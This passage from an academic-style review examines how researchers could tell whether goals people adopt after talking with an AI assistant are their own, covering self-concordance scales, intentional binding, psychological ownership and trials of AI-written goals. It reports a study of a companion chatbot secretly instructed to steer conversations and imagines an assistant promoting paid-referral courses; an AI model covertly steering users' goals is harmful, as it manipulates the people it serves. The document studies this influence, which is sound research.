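Sezer and colleagues therefore analysed autonomous and controlled reasons separately as well as together. The two are often only weakly correlated, so people can have plenty of both. Autonomous reasons correlated with progress. Controlled reasons did not, but they correlated with ambivalence about goals, disengagement from them and frustration of psychological needs.

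Combining autonomous and controlled reasons into one score can also hide which one produced a result. Among 292 Chinese students in Cao and Ma's study, the combined score correlated .74 with autonomous reasons and −.86 with controlled ones, because the students differed more in how pressured they felt than in how interested they were. A low score in that sample is therefore a slightly better sign of pressure than of low interest.

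Reporting both totals is more informative than reporting only the combined score, because readers can't recover the totals from the difference between them. One argument for the combined score is that it captures the balance between motives. Howard, Gagné and Bureau, in *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, cite research in which people with mixed motives did well as long as the autonomous ones were stronger. Sezer and colleagues also say that their more detailed model is not necessarily better than the simpler one.

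### Do the reasons form one continuum?

The formula assumes that the four reasons lie along a single dimension, with conviction and enjoyment on one side and guilt and pressure on the other. To test this ordering, Ryan and Connell gave each pair of reasons 3 points if the two were neighbours, 2 if they were one step further apart and 1 if they were at opposite ends, then checked whether pairs with more points had larger squared correlations. The match was good, at .79. But squaring treats a correlation of −.30 the same as one of .30, even though a continuum would lead us to expect a negative correlation between pressure and enjoyment. Chemolli and Gagné later showed that the test supported a continuum even in datasets that clearly differed in how well they fitted one.

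In 2014 Chemolli and Gagné applied a much stricter method, Rasch analysis, to two established questionnaires, one about work and one about education. The method checks whether answers behave like measurements on a single scale. They found no continuum and concluded that the reasons differ in kind.

Howard and colleagues then pooled 486 samples with more than 205,000 participants. The reasons fell in the predicted order across work, education, sport and exercise, and a single dimension described the pattern of correlations almost perfectly. They argue that Rasch analysis is too restrictive because it fits poorly whenever anything besides the main dimension affects the answers. This argument seems right, though limited. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a later analysis of 344 samples by Howard, Bureau and colleagues, attributes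 the effects of each kind of motivation partly to how autonomous it is and partly to characteristics of its own.

The formula can be wrong even if the reasons are in the right order, because it also depends on the distances between them. Howard, Gagné and Bureau found that introjected reasons fall near the middle of the range, about as far from identified reasons as from external ones. Introjected reasons correlated .60 with identified reasons and .31 with intrinsic ones, so it is questionable to subtract them as if they were the opposite of conviction. One explanation for these correlations is that many introjection scales mix shame with pride, which is more pleasant. This explanation fits Sheldon and Elliot's item less well, because that item mentions only shame, guilt and anxiety.

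Other weights give other answers. The relative autonomy index, an older score from the same tradition, counts the extremes double:

relative autonomy = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

The first nurse now scores 6 + 5 − 4 − 4 = 3, and the second scores 2 + 3 − 1 − 2 = 2. They no longer tie, although neither has changed her ratings. Critics call these weights arbitrary, but equal weights also need a justification. Researchers would do better to publish all four ratings, with the two totals as a summary.

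### Satisfaction with a tool

Self-determination theory also has scales that measure satisfaction of its three basic needs. Researchers who study people's experience of technology have used such scales more than they have asked about people's reasons. In *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, Bennett and Mekler (2024) argue that this work neglects the user's relationship to the goal, including why it matters to them.

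The METUX framework (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) separates need satisfaction at the interface from need satisfaction in a person's wider behaviour and in their life. At the interface, the nurse may feel competent because she found the entry requirements in minutes, autonomous because she could ask whatever she liked, and understood because the assistant responded to her complaints about nights. None of these feelings is about the degree. Even if her life as a whole is going better, she might not endorse this goal. Conversely, someone can find a program infuriating while using it to write a book she has wanted to write since she was twenty.

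Bennett and Mekler asked 497 people to describe a technology they used regularly and felt either good or not good about. Participants rated their need satisfaction, mood and reasons for use, and the researchers looked for common combinations of reasons. They added two categories of reasons to the familiar four: integrated motivation, in which an activity fits a person's other goals and values, and amotivation, which is acting without real intention. They found five common combinations, or profiles. In the one they call hedonic amotivation, people enjoyed the activity but used the technology compulsively, in a way they considered unhealthy.

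This finding is a problem for the self-concordance formula, which counts enjoyment as autonomous. Like Frankfurt's addict, people can enjoy something and wish they did not want it. A person might spend every evening planning a new career with an assistant because the planning is fun, and rate the goal highly for enjoyment, without thinking it worth pursuing. Researchers can guard against this by examining the identified rating separately and by asking every question about the goal itself, since "Why do you want this degree?" is easy to confuse with "Why do you use this assistant?" in a long questionnaire.

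Another reason not to treat need satisfaction as a sign that people have kept their own goals is that it could have helped change them. According to self-determination theory, people internalize goals more readily in settings that satisfy their basic needs. If so, an assistant that makes the nurse feel capable and understood is more likely to pass on a goal than one that annoys her.

### A goal from an AI can score as high as any other

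The theory does not treat internalization as a defect. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two ways of taking in something from outside. In introjection, a person adopts a demand without fully accepting it and still feels pressured by it. In integration, the demand becomes part of how she sees herself. Which one occurs depends partly on the social setting. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reports that fully internalized motivation, like intrinsic motivation, is associated with high-quality learning and good personal adjustment.

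Suppose one nurse has wanted to run a ward for ten years and another first heard of the idea from an assistant three weeks ago. Both now rate the degree 4 for enjoyment, 5 for importance, and 1 each for guilt and outside pressure, so both score +7 out of a possible +8. If the second nurse has internalized the goal, her answers are honest and the scale is working as intended. But a researcher can't tell from her score whether the assistant replaced the goal she arrived with. Whether such a replacement would make the new goal any less hers depends on whether endorsing a goal is enough to make it one's own, which is a philosophical dispute that ratings can't settle.

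The wording of the items makes the problem worse for AI assistance. An assistant that simply proposes a degree will not seem to want it for the nurse or to demand anything of her, so she has no reason to rate the external item highly. The identified item measures whether she believes the goal is important, and a persuasive list of benefits could raise that rating directly. An assistant could therefore change someone's ambitions and raise their self-concordance score in the same conversation. An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because an AI coaching trial that found no change in self-concordance does not show that participants' goals stayed the same.

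High scores should not count as evidence of manipulation either. The nurse may score +7 because the assistant helped her see what she cared about. The theory also distinguishes autonomy from independence, so accepting guidance does not make a person less autonomous. Howard, Gagné and Bureau give the example of a patient who willingly lets a physician decide.

The scale is more informative when it shows incomplete internalization. If the nurse rates guilt at 5 and importance at 2 for a degree the assistant proposed, she has probably taken on an obligation she doesn't believe in. A researcher could find such cases by collecting the four ratings for all of a person's goals, including those she held before the conversation and has since dropped, and recording who first raised each one.

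### How stable the score is

A self-concordance score describes one goal at one time, so a study of change has to specify whether people are rating the same goal again or naming a new one. Cao and Ma asked 98 students for their primary goal twice, three months apart, and apparently let them give a different goal the second time. The two scores correlated .44. The average barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.39, but the published figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.0 on the scale from −6 to +6. A two-point rise in one student over three months would not be unusual, even without an intervention. Some of this variation must be measurement error, since the score rests on only four ratings, and some may come from students who had changed goals.

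Horvát, Dávid and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease*, avoided the second problem by asking patients about the same health goals at the start, after three months and after six. They analysed data from 123 of the 418 people they recruited, and scored autonomous and controlled reasons separately. Autonomous reasons predicted more positive emotions about the goal at the next survey. Controlled reasons at the start predicted more negative emotions about it three months later. But positive emotions at three months also predicted more autonomous reasons at six months, so feeling good about a goal may lead people to report more autonomous reasons for pursuing it.

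General mood could have a similar effect. The same team's pilot study, *Improving disease management of patients with inflammatory bowel disease* (Horvát, Dávid and colleagues, 2023), found that patients with a stronger general tendency to be anxious were likely to score lower on self-concordance (a correlation of −.46). Pursuing other people's goals may make patients anxious, or anxious patients may feel more guilt and pressure about whatever they pursue. The researchers tested models in both directions but could not tell from a single survey which was right. A warm, encouraging chatbot might therefore raise self-concordance scores simply by cheering people up. To check for this, researchers would have to measure mood as well and include a comparison group that got the encouragement without any suggestions about goals.

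### Other ways to measure motives

Ehrlich doubts that autonomy is the only dimension on which reasons differ in quality. Ehrlich instead uses the goal-striving reasons framework, which classifies reasons both by whether people are pursuing something they want or avoiding something they fear and by whether the reason concerns themselves or their surroundings.

| | Concerns oneself | Concerns one's surroundings |
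|---|---|---|
| Moving toward something | Pleasure | Altruism |
| Moving away from something | Fear of losing self-esteem | Necessity |

The framework's clearest addition is altruism. A nurse who wants to become a manager so that her colleagues get fairer rotas could express this on Sheldon and Elliot's scale only by saying the goal is important. Ehrlich reports that the framework has sometimes predicted well-being better than self-concordance has. Like self-concordance, though, it doesn't show where a goal came from, since people can adopt a goal from an assistant and pursue it for pleasure or to help others.

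Ehrlich also tested a training course intended to improve people's reasons for pursuing their goals. Participants examined their four most important goals and, among other exercises, wrote down how each could benefit other people. In two groups, of 41 and 40 people, the quality of their reasons improved from before the course to about two weeks after it. Neither group was compared with people who didn't take the course, so other factors may explain some of the improvement. A chatbot could easily lead these exercises in conversation. They are meant to change the reasons people report while leaving many of the goals in place, so a study of AI assistance should record changes in reasons separately from changes in goals.

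All these questionnaires depend on people knowing their own motives. Researchers who study implicit motives assume that people often don't. An implicit motive is a lasting tendency to find certain experiences rewarding, whether or not the person is aware of it. Roch, Rösch and Schultheiss (2017), in *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments*, describe the usual method, in which people write stories about ambiguous pictures, such as a captain talking to a passenger, and trained coders look for imagery related to power, achievement and affiliation. Someone whose characters keep trying to influence one another scores high on the need for power, which in this research means taking pleasure in having an impact on others.

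Implicit motive scores are almost uncorrelated with what people say about their own motives. Roch and colleagues cite a study of more than 300 people whose personal goals matched their self-descriptions but not their implicit motives. They also cite evidence that people feel better when they make progress on goals that fit their implicit motives, while progress on other goals does little to improve how they feel.

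In their own experiment, Roch and colleagues randomly assigned 74 German students to receive feedback on the match between their motives and goals, feedback plus training to improve the match, or nothing. Nine weeks after the first measurement, the match had improved in the treated groups for power and achievement, most consistently in the group that received training. Depressive symptoms fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and happiness and life satisfaction did not change. With only 22 to 27 students per group, the study could easily have missed modest benefits.

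Implicit motives could help check self-reports. The nurse might sincerely rate a management degree as important and enjoyable because the assistant described it so well, but she is less likely to have adjusted her stories about a ship's captain to match. If she had written them before the conversation, a researcher could see whether the degree suits her motives better or worse than the goal it replaced. But the method is laborious, and its results depend on the coders. Roch and colleagues had to exclude two participants whose motive profiles changed when their stories were coded again. The three motives are also so broad that, like broad values, they fit many different goals.

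Implicit motives may not determine whether a goal is a person's own. A nurse who gets little pleasure from influencing people may still believe that her ward needs a better manager and decide to become one. That goal fits her values but not her implicit motives, and she could reasonably regard it as her own. Such mismatches are also common among people who have never discussed their goals with an AI, so a mismatch after a conversation is informative only if a researcher knows how often mismatches occur without such a conversation.

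## What do measures of the sense of agency tell us?

Researchers who study the sense of agency ask people directly how much control they had. They also measure errors in how people perceive time, a method that, like those used to study implicit motives, doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. Both methods can help show whether people experience themselves as causing something, such as a sound or a movement on a screen, but neither was meant to show whose idea the action was.

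### Feeling and judgement

When you flip a switch and the light comes on, you normally feel, without thinking about it, that you turned it on. This immediate sense of having done something is the feeling of agency. People tend to notice it only when something goes wrong, such as when the light stays off. The judgement of agency is the conclusion that you caused something, which you reach afterwards using whatever you know about the situation. If you learn that a flatmate pressed another switch at the same moment, you may conclude that you didn't turn on the light, even though it felt as if you had.

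Researchers usually measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how far they were in control or caused an outcome. They mostly measure the feeling of agency through intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported in 2002. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, and many researchers have taken a larger error as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

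The Libet clock is one of two common ways to measure binding. Participants watch a small rotating clock hand, press a key whenever they like and hear a tone, usually 250 milliseconds later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Typically, they place the press too late and the tone too early. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) reports an experiment modelled on Haggard's in which 19 people perceived a 250-millisecond gap as about 207 milliseconds, a binding effect of 43 milliseconds. When they triggered the tone by tapping their own arm instead of pressing a button, the effect was 109 milliseconds.

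With interval estimation, participants simply say how long the gap was. This is quicker, and it works in tasks where people need to look at something other than a clock, but it doesn't show whether the action or the effect shifted. In this invented example, a participant estimates gaps that all last 400 milliseconds:

| What happens first | What happens next | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
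| She presses a key | A tone | 340 | −60 |
| An experimenter pushes her finger onto the key | A tone | 345 | −55 |
| A tone sounds | Another tone | 390 | −10 |

Her error of 60 milliseconds overstates the binding, because she also underestimates gaps between events she didn't cause. Compared with the two tones, the effect is 390 − 340 = 50 milliseconds. But the experimenter's push produces nearly the same effect, so only 345 − 340 = 5 milliseconds could be due to her decision to press the key. A researcher who never tested the push might attribute all 50 milliseconds to her intention.

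### Help from a computer, and orders to one

In 2012, Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation to study computer assistance. Participants used a mouse to hit targets on a screen as quickly and accurately as they could. An algorithm helped by pulling the cursor toward the targets, at one of four levels from no help to very obvious. Each hit caused a beep after a random delay, and participants estimated the delay. They retained their sense of agency up to a certain level of assistance, but beyond it binding fell detectably, even though the computer had correctly interpreted what they were trying to do.

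Coyle suggested that there might be a "sweet spot" where assistance improves performance without making people feel less in control, though this needed replication. The experimenters had told everyone to hit the targets, so the experiment only tested help with achieving a goal that participants had been given.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who ordered a computer to act instead of acting themselves. They adapted an earlier experiment in which a leader's key press prompted a follower to press another key. In that earlier experiment, leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the final outcome.

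Their first study ran online, and the analysis covered 35 people. Each key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and then a square moved that way. In half of the rounds, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. After each round, they estimated the length of one of the three gaps between these events, which lasted between 200 and 700 milliseconds. They underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement, and showed no clear error for the gap between the beep and the voice. Choosing the direction made no difference to their estimates.

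Didion and colleagues suspected that the beep was a distraction and that participants didn't care where a square went. In their second study, which analysed data from 47 people, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Participants now underestimated the gap between their key press and the computer's voice by 42 milliseconds on average. They overestimated the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement by 31 milliseconds, but this overestimate could have been chance. As in the first study, choosing the direction had no effect on these estimates.

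But choosing the direction did affect participants' judgements. They periodically rated how far they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 to 4. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ones when the computer had, even if the computer's choice had won them points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people did not feel agency over the final outcome, but judged that they had caused it when the outcome was meaningful and their command was specific. The evidence that specificity matters is good, but the evidence about meaning is weaker because participants in the first study, where the outcome was meaningless, never gave these ratings.

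The timing results are also compatible with some feeling of agency over the outcome. Estimation errors depended on the length of the gap, so the researchers adjusted for length and analysed what remained of each error. These remainders average zero across all the trials used in the adjustment. The researchers seem to have made one adjustment for both gaps. If so, a negative average for one gap nearly guarantees a positive average for the other. The results can therefore show that binding was stronger for the voice than for the ghost's movement, but not that it was absent for the movement.

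A single online timing result is also weak evidence. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues compared estimating a gap's length with reproducing it by pressing a key twice, using the same online platform for both. The two methods often gave opposing patterns. With estimation, people judged some gaps of between one and two seconds as longer when they had started them than when they had only watched, the reverse of binding. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to their comparison condition, and other researchers have found binding online.

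### Does intentional binding depend on intention?

The strongest challenge to intentional binding is that it may have little to do with intention. In 2012, Buehner reported that it also occurs when a machine, not a person, is the cause, and argued that people perceive causes and effects as closer together in general. Predictability may also explain the effect. In Haggard's original experiment, participants knew when they were about to press a key, but they could not predict the involuntary twitches caused by a magnetic pulse to the brain. In 2019, Kirsch and colleagues made the two kinds of movement equally predictable and found no difference between them on the Libet clock.

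Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) tested this with interval estimation in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*. They ran two experiments with 43 people in each. Sometimes participants pressed a key themselves, sometimes an experimenter pushed their finger down, and sometimes they just observed two events. In one experiment a tone followed the first event, and in the other a light bulb came on. A cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so participants could always anticipate it. The actual gaps between the two events averaged 450 milliseconds.

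| First event | Average estimate before a tone | Average estimate before a light |
|---|---|---|
| Participant presses the key | 287 | 245 |
| Experimenter pushes the participant's finger | 303 | 238 |
| No movement | 336 | 274 |

If intention caused binding, people should have given clearly shorter estimates when they pressed the key themselves than when the experimenter pushed their finger. With the light, their estimates were slightly longer. Kong and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it. The value for intention was 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against an effect, and 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive and does not rule out a small effect. People did perceive the gap as shorter when they pressed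 the key than when nobody moved, which the researchers attribute to prediction and to sensations from the movement.

Some evidence still connects binding to voluntary action. Kong, who also led these experiments, cites research in which coercion reduced binding even though people carried out their actions normally. In another study that made movements predictable, intention produced binding over gaps of 600 milliseconds but not 250. However, the keyboard caused the involuntary movements by moving people's fingers upward, so they also felt different from the voluntary ones.

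Others defend binding as a measure of something else. Toida (2026) argues in *Forced Yet Free* that it can still help show how people connect an action and its outcome into one causal sequence. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that it mainly reflects how predictable movements and their effects are, but that it may be useful for measuring how well two partners regulate each other's actions. These are reasonable uses, but a finding that an AI tool "preserves intentional binding" would not show that its users act on their own intentions.

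Binding can also differ from the agency people report. In two virtual-reality experiments by Mariano (2026), participants reported more agency when they moved than when something else moved them, whether or not an avatar copied their movements. They showed binding only when the avatar copied them and the effect followed within 200 milliseconds.

### Why control over an action doesn't reveal who chose it

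Even a perfect measure of control over actions and outcomes would not show who chose the goal. Toida gives the example of an experimenter who tells a participant to pick up a particular object. The participant controls her hand and gets the result she intended, but she did not choose the object. Likewise, the nurse controls her fingers when she applies for the management degree, and she causes the confirmation email to arrive. She could feel fully in control of her action and its result whether she had spent ten years wanting to run a ward or had accepted the assistant's suggestion without thinking.

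Having a choice may affect these measures, but not reliably. Toida cites one study in which people showed more binding when they had more options, and another in which choice changed their ratings of agency but not their binding.

People also feel more in control when they can select an action easily, according to *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, although this ease doesn't indicate how much effect the action will have. The experiments used simple cursor tasks, so the findings may not apply to career choices. If they do, an assistant that narrows forty degree courses to three could make the nurse feel more in control by doing most of the selecting for her.

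Kong therefore proposes that researchers measure decision-level agency separately from agency over movements and outcomes. Kong's examples include "I committed to this goal" and "I deliberately refrained from acting." On this view, deciding is a mental action, so if the nurse decides not to apply, she has done something even though she hasn't moved. Kong cites an experiment as evidence that mental actions can produce a sense of agency. Participants reported similar agency whether they believed they had triggered a sound with a thought or with a movement.

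Hardly anyone has measured decision-level agency, so Kong offers predictions to test. One is that when an AI strongly suggests a choice, people who adopt it will report less agency over the decision but score the same on measures of control over the outcome. A researcher could test this by asking people to commit silently to one of two options, with or without an AI's suggestion.

A drop in these ratings would be informative, but the absence of a drop would be hard to interpret, because people can report only the influence they notice. A magician, for example, can steer someone to a particular card while leaving them convinced that they chose freely. The nurse might say that the decision was entirely her own either because the assistant had little influence or because she didn't notice its influence. Toida similarly warns that a strong sense of authorship may sometimes mean that the source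 of an influence is hard to recognise.

More specific questions would help a little, because a question about "control" would combine three experiences that Toida distinguishes: having decided, having been able to choose something else, and having been free of guidance. The nurse might say that she decided on the degree and could have chosen something else, but that the assistant guided her.

### What, when and how

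*A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, 2023) divides control over a goal into deciding what to do, when to act and how to act. In three experiments, either another person or an AI could take one or more of these decisions away from participants. Losing any of the three reduced the agency participants experienced, and in workplace settings it also reduced their motivation to pursue the goal. Whether a person or an AI imposed the restriction made almost no difference. The effect of losing more than one decision was roughly the sum of the effects of losing each.

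This is a problem for anyone who uses a general agency rating to detect a change of goal. Suppose the nurse chose the degree herself, but the assistant scheduled her coursework and told her which modules to take. She might report less agency than a colleague who accepted the assistant's choice of degree but planned everything else herself. The ratings would suggest that the nurse had lost more control, even though only her colleague got her goal from the assistant. Asking separately about what, when and how would reveal the difference, if both women knew who had decided what.

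Participants in these experiments faced restrictions, whereas an assistant usually makes suggestions that people are free to refuse. Zhang and colleagues show that people respond when someone takes a decision away from them. This doesn't show whether they would respond the same way after willingly handing the decision over, or after accepting a suggestion that left every option open.

### Reports from everyday use

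Beacock and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in 2025. They use "agency" more broadly, to mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. Participants described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with complex systems and institutions. Some credited chatbots with major changes in their lives. For example, a flight attendant said AI had helped her overcome a lack of skills and become a DJ.

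People whose lives were unpredictable reported the largest gains. One woman, who had several jobs and little support from friends or family, said a chatbot had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with more stable lives tended to use chatbots for narrower purposes and report smaller gains. A semiconductor worker in his twenties reported none because, he said, his upbringing had already taught him that he had a say in his life.

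Participants who were unsure of their abilities, their values or the future they wanted often deferred more to AI. One kept revising her work emails because she believed whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than anything she could write. If this pattern holds more widely, the people most likely to take a goal from an assistant may also be the least able to tell whether it suits them.

These interviews are good evidence that many regular users feel more capable, but weaker evidence that they are more capable. Beacock and colleagues note that their methods can't establish causes, and some participants feared they were losing skills. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The researchers also recruited only daily users, so they would have missed people who tried chatbots, gained nothing and stopped. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, funded the study.

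The reports are even weaker evidence of where people's goals came from, because people can feel better able to act on their wishes whatever the source of those wishes. One business owner said that AI was bringing out "a version of me that I need to be", and credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She clearly welcomed the changes, and most people would agree that leaving was good for her. But a new recruit to a cult might also say that the group was bringing out the person she needed to be, so we can't tell from such statements whether someone would endorse a shift in her goals on reflection or reject it.

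Interviewers can learn more if they know how the chatbot was instructed to behave. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it two conversational strategies. In some periods, they instructed it to explore each topic in depth, even if the user tried to deflect. In others, they instructed it to get bored and change the subject. The 22 participants, whose average age was 24, chatted with Day for an average of 3.4 hours each over about a month, and 18 of them experienced both strategies. They knew they would be talking to an AI but didn't know about the strategies.

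Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each participant in three stages. Participants first went through their own conversations and picked out notable moments. They then read excerpts from other people's conversations with Day. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's strategies, its profile of them, its stored memories and its goals for each conversation.

Participants noticed some of the steering. They described Day as pushy when it dug into a topic, and one said that it had "railroaded the conversation into different paths". Many resisted. One answered Day's questions with her own, which she said was to make Day work for her. But 12 of the 22 participants also changed how they behaved in response to Day. One stopped teasing it because he felt guilty, and another found she had started using exclamation marks because Day did.

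Seeing the hidden instructions made some participants feel empowered and others disenchanted. Twelve wanted a way to set limits, such as telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". Yun and colleagues had no comparison group and switched strategies on fixed dates, so they can't separate the effects of a strategy from those of growing familiarity. They also studied who controlled the conversation but didn't examine whether people left it with new goals.

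In the historical test of ownership, a researcher shows the nurse the transcript. The staged interview suggests an addition to this test. The researcher could also show her the assistant's instructions, and ask her where her interest in management came from both before and after she sees them. Suppose the instructions were to promote courses from a university that had paid for referrals. If she then said that she no longer wanted the degree, and would not have wanted it without the promotion, this would be better evidence of an unendorsed goal shift than any rating of agency she had given beforehand.

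## What happens when AI writes or helps to set a personal goal?

Measures of agency assess what people control. Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours, is closer to the question of whose goal the nurse is pursuing. In two randomized trials from 2026, researchers tested AI help with personal goals and followed participants for two weeks. In one trial, a language model wrote the goals, and people felt less ownership of them and acted on fewer of them. In the other, people who set their own goals with an AI coach made more progress than people who had no support.

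### How a goal comes to feel like "mine"

The theory of psychological ownership began in research on workplaces, where employees often feel that a project or company is theirs even though they have no legal claim to it. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, distinguished the roots of this feeling (the needs it meets) from its routes (the ways it develops). The three routes are control over the thing, investment of self (putting time, effort and ideas into it) and intimate knowledge of it.

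If the nurse wrote her own career goal, she would follow all three. She would choose between management and teaching, spend an evening finding the right words, and know why she had rejected the alternatives. If an assistant handed her a finished goal, she would have done none of this, but she could still do some of it later by changing the goal or working toward it for months. The theory gives us reason to expect low ownership on the first day, but not to expect it to last.

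Chi and colleagues adapted four statements from this research, and people rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "I feel like these are *my* goals". Two others are about having a strong feeling of owning the goals and feeling personally connected to them. The fourth is scored in reverse because agreeing with it means finding it hard to see the goals as one's own.

These statements measure only how much people feel a goal is their own. People could also read "my goals" as either the goals they wrote or the goals they want to achieve. The nurse might give a low rating because the assistant worded the goal, even though she wants the degree. She might also give a high rating to a goal she would never have had without the assistant.

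### Earlier research on AI-written text

Most earlier studies of ownership and AI were about writing. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes a study in which an AI wrote entire postcards. People felt little ownership of the messages but didn't credit the AI as the author, a pattern known as the AI ghostwriter effect. Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts.

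In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with AI suggestions that they could accept or ignore one sentence at a time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1.0 points lower for the AI-assisted texts, though some of this gap may reflect the different types of writing. Half of the participants got suggestions that imitated their own style. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, and the share of their text that came from AI suggestions was about five percentage points higher. An assistant that imitates a user's style may therefore write more of a text while making the user feel that it is more her own.

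Chi and colleagues point out that a goal is only useful if it affects what a person does after setting it, whereas an email has served its purpose once someone sends it.

### When AI writes the goals

In the experiment Chi and colleagues ran in early 2026, all 470 participants first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what had been rewarding or frustrating. One group then read a paragraph about SMART goals, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three of their own. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals, written in the first person. People in this group had to retype their goals word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing. They could not edit the goals or ask for different ones.

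| Average rating | Self-written goals | AI-written goals | Cohen's d (positive if self-written goals scored higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | −2.26 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
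| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 |

The small difference in clarity could have been chance. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the goals for quality, but four people who rated a sample of 90 goals found a similar gap. Quality here only means fitting the SMART formula, which GPT-5.2 had instructions to follow. A goal to read twelve novels by June could score very well even if the person doesn't want to read more.

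The average ownership rating for AI-written goals was just above the middle of the scale, so participants as a group did not reject them. Their ratings varied much more than those of people who had written their own goals, with a standard deviation of 1.90 compared with 0.86. Some people evidently felt ownership of their AI-written goals, while others felt little connection to them.

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned, in similar numbers from each group. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The gap is 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 36). People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have made them easier to remember. Ownership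 of the AI-written goals averaged 4.23 at this point, which is little sign that people had begun to internalize them.

Chi and colleagues then used mediation analyses to examine what accounted for these differences. Ownership accounted for at least 84% of the gap in commitment, importance and confidence, while SMART quality explained none of it. The result for importance is not very informative, because participants rated importance by whether a goal "reflects what I truly want", which is close to asking whether it is theirs. The result for action is more interesting but less certain. Ownership accounted for 32% of the gap in what people did, leaving most of it unexplained, and the confidence interval for its contribution only just excluded zero (0.02 to 0.81, in the units of a logistic model).

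The loss of ownership was greatest among people with low general self-efficacy, meaning little belief in their ability to succeed at things. The estimated drop in commitment due to lost ownership was 1.57 points for someone one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points for someone one standard deviation above it. But this interaction explained only 1.5% of the variation in ownership, so self-efficacy poorly predicts how a particular person will react.

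Chi and colleagues find this troubling because they expect people with low self-efficacy to be the most likely to seek AI help. In Beacock and colleagues' interviews, participants who doubted their abilities often deferred more to chatbots, which gives that expectation some support. But such people don't necessarily come to feel that the goals an AI suggests are their own. They may follow its advice while feeling less attached to it than a more confident person would.

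### How much of the difference is due to AI authorship?

Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to authorship, because both groups wrote the same kind of reflection. But the groups also ended up with different goals. Suppose the nurse wrote that night shifts were exhausting and her back hurt. GPT-5.2 might have given her goals about sleep, stretching and saving money, while her own goal might have been to run a ward, which she hadn't mentioned because the questions were about the past. She would then feel little ownership of the AI's goals because they were wrong for her, whoever had written them.

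People who wrote their own goals could choose something they were already doing. Someone who runs twice a week can set a running goal and truthfully report two weeks later that she has acted on it, without being any more motivated than before. The experiment didn't record what people were already doing, so we can't tell how much of the 26-point gap came from this.

Participants also self-reported whether they had taken "at least one concrete action" toward each goal and, if so, described it, but nobody checked their answers. Those who had chosen their own goals may have been more eager to appear consistent. Even a small step would count, such as one short walk toward a goal of running a marathon.

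Chi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reported less ownership because they knew an AI had written their goals. The source of a goal can be much harder to identify in ordinary conversation. The nurse's AI assistant mentioned managers' hours and asked about her future, and the nurse may remember the idea of a degree as her own. The experiment shows how people react to goals they know came from an AI. They may react quite differently to goals that emerge from a long chat.

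No group received goals from another person, either. People might feel just as little ownership of three goals that a human coach wrote after reading their reflection. We can't assume they would react the same way, though, because people treat human and AI authors differently. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study in which people were more willing to credit human ghostwriters than AI ones.

The study closest to the missing comparison predates the widespread use of chatbots. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, recruited about 259 people for an experiment on choosing goals. Participants in two groups listed at least five goals of their own and estimated how valuable each was and how long it would take. An application then assigned them one to pursue first, using an algorithm in one group and random choice in the other. Participants in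 a third group only named their most important goal for the coming week.

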